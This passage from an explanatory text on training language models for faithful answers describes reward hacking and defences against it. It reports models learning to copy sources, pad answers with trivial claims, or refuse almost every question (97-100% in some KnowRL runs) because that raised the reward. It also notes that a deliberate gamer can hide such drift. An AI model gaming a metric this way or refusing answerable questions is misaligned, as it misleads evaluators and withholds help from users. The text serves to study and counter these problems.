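Jiang and colleagues set out to fool the metric, and a company seeking a high leaderboard rank could do the same. In the training experiments, the models learned to copy, pad or refuse without being told to, because doing so raised the reward.

Some changes do not come from the reward. Amatya and colleagues traced FAITH's one-word answers, which look like an attempt to avoid errors, to the supervised training before reinforcement learning. That training used short answers from quiz-style datasets and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Reinforcement learning left the length at 3.

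A developer can also cause drift without training the model. Someone who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score will tend to choose a prompt that makes the model quote more, write less or decline to answer more often.

Drift is usually easy to see if the developer tracks answer length, copying, refusals and relevance along with the score. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, for example, the answers became four fifths shorter. Someone who games a metric on purpose can avoid such signs by adding only a few safe sentences to each answer. A leaderboard therefore also needs people to read a sample of the answers and to update a filter as new tricks appear.

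### Costs per claim, checklists and relevance

One defence against padding is to charge for every claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, before writing an answer. The reward for $N$ claims is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost, which they set at 0.6. A correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. Without the cost, wrong claims would lose nothing and the model could list as many guesses as it liked.

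The penalty discourages guesses but not obvious truths. An answer with six correct claims out of eight earns $6 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and adding eight trivially true claims raises this to 4.4. Liu and Wang therefore also have a model check the whole output for relevance, and an output that fails gets a reward of −1 however many of its claims are correct. With both measures, their Llama 3.1 model reached 84.4% accuracy on FactBench, a set of difficult factual questions, compared with 77.1% for the method of Chen and colleagues. The comparison isn't quite fair because their model supplies its own list of claims, while VeriScore extracts the claims from the other model's answers. As the differences between extractors show, how the claims are obtained can change a score by itself.

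After training, a developer can drop every claim whose confidence is below a threshold. This raises precision but loses information, so the researchers plotted accuracy against recall on a benchmark that lists the facts a good answer should include. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best balance between the two. A penalty of 1.0, under which even a correct claim earns nothing, made the model too cautious.

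Leaving out claims can also raise an answer's precision. One safeguard is to check the answer against a list of facts it should include. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each question from the model before training, checked their claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones as a list of facts the model could already state. Part of the reward is the share of these facts that a new answer states correctly. Other parts score the truthfulness of all its claims and penalise excessive length. They report that training on FActScore alone consistently gave up recall for precision, and that their method achieved the best balance of the two.

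For grounded generation, the list would have to contain the points from the source that answer the question. The list for the parking question would then be empty, and copying the notice would earn no credit for coverage. A person or a model still has to write the lists, and a model might list whatever it would have put in its own answer anyway.

### Rewards for declining to answer

When the source doesn't answer the question, the model should say so, and the reward for saying so has to be higher than the reward for guessing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two schemes. The first gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a refusal scores the same as an error and a model can't lower its reward by guessing. The second gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. A model with probability $p$ of being correct then scores $2p-1$ on average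 if it answers, so answering is better than refusing only when $p$ is above one half.

The table gives averages over four question sets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that received retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Refusal counts as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Refusal counts as 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

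With the second scheme, the model's rate of correct answers fell by about 8 points and its rate of wrong answers fell by 29. That trade would make more sense where wrong answers do serious harm, as in a hospital. Wei and colleagues graded the answers against reference answers, not the documents, so a correct answer earned +1 even if the documents didn't support it. The results therefore don't show whether the model became more faithful to its sources.

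If the reward for refusing is too high, the model may refuse almost every question. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. An attempt with probability $p$ of being correct earns $3p-1$ on average, so refusing earns more whenever $p$ is below two thirds. Four of their training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. A fifth, which followed the published procedure more closely, kept refusals near 0.2%, so the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome.

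The published KnowRL model's accuracy rose because the count left out its refusals. Training had raised its share of refusals from 10% to 93%. Refusing may well have been sensible, since before training the model had been right on only 2% of the questions it attempted.

To use such a reward with supplied documents, a developer needs to know which questions the documents contain answers to. A refusal should earn less than a supported answer if the documents contain the answer, and more than copied text if they don't.
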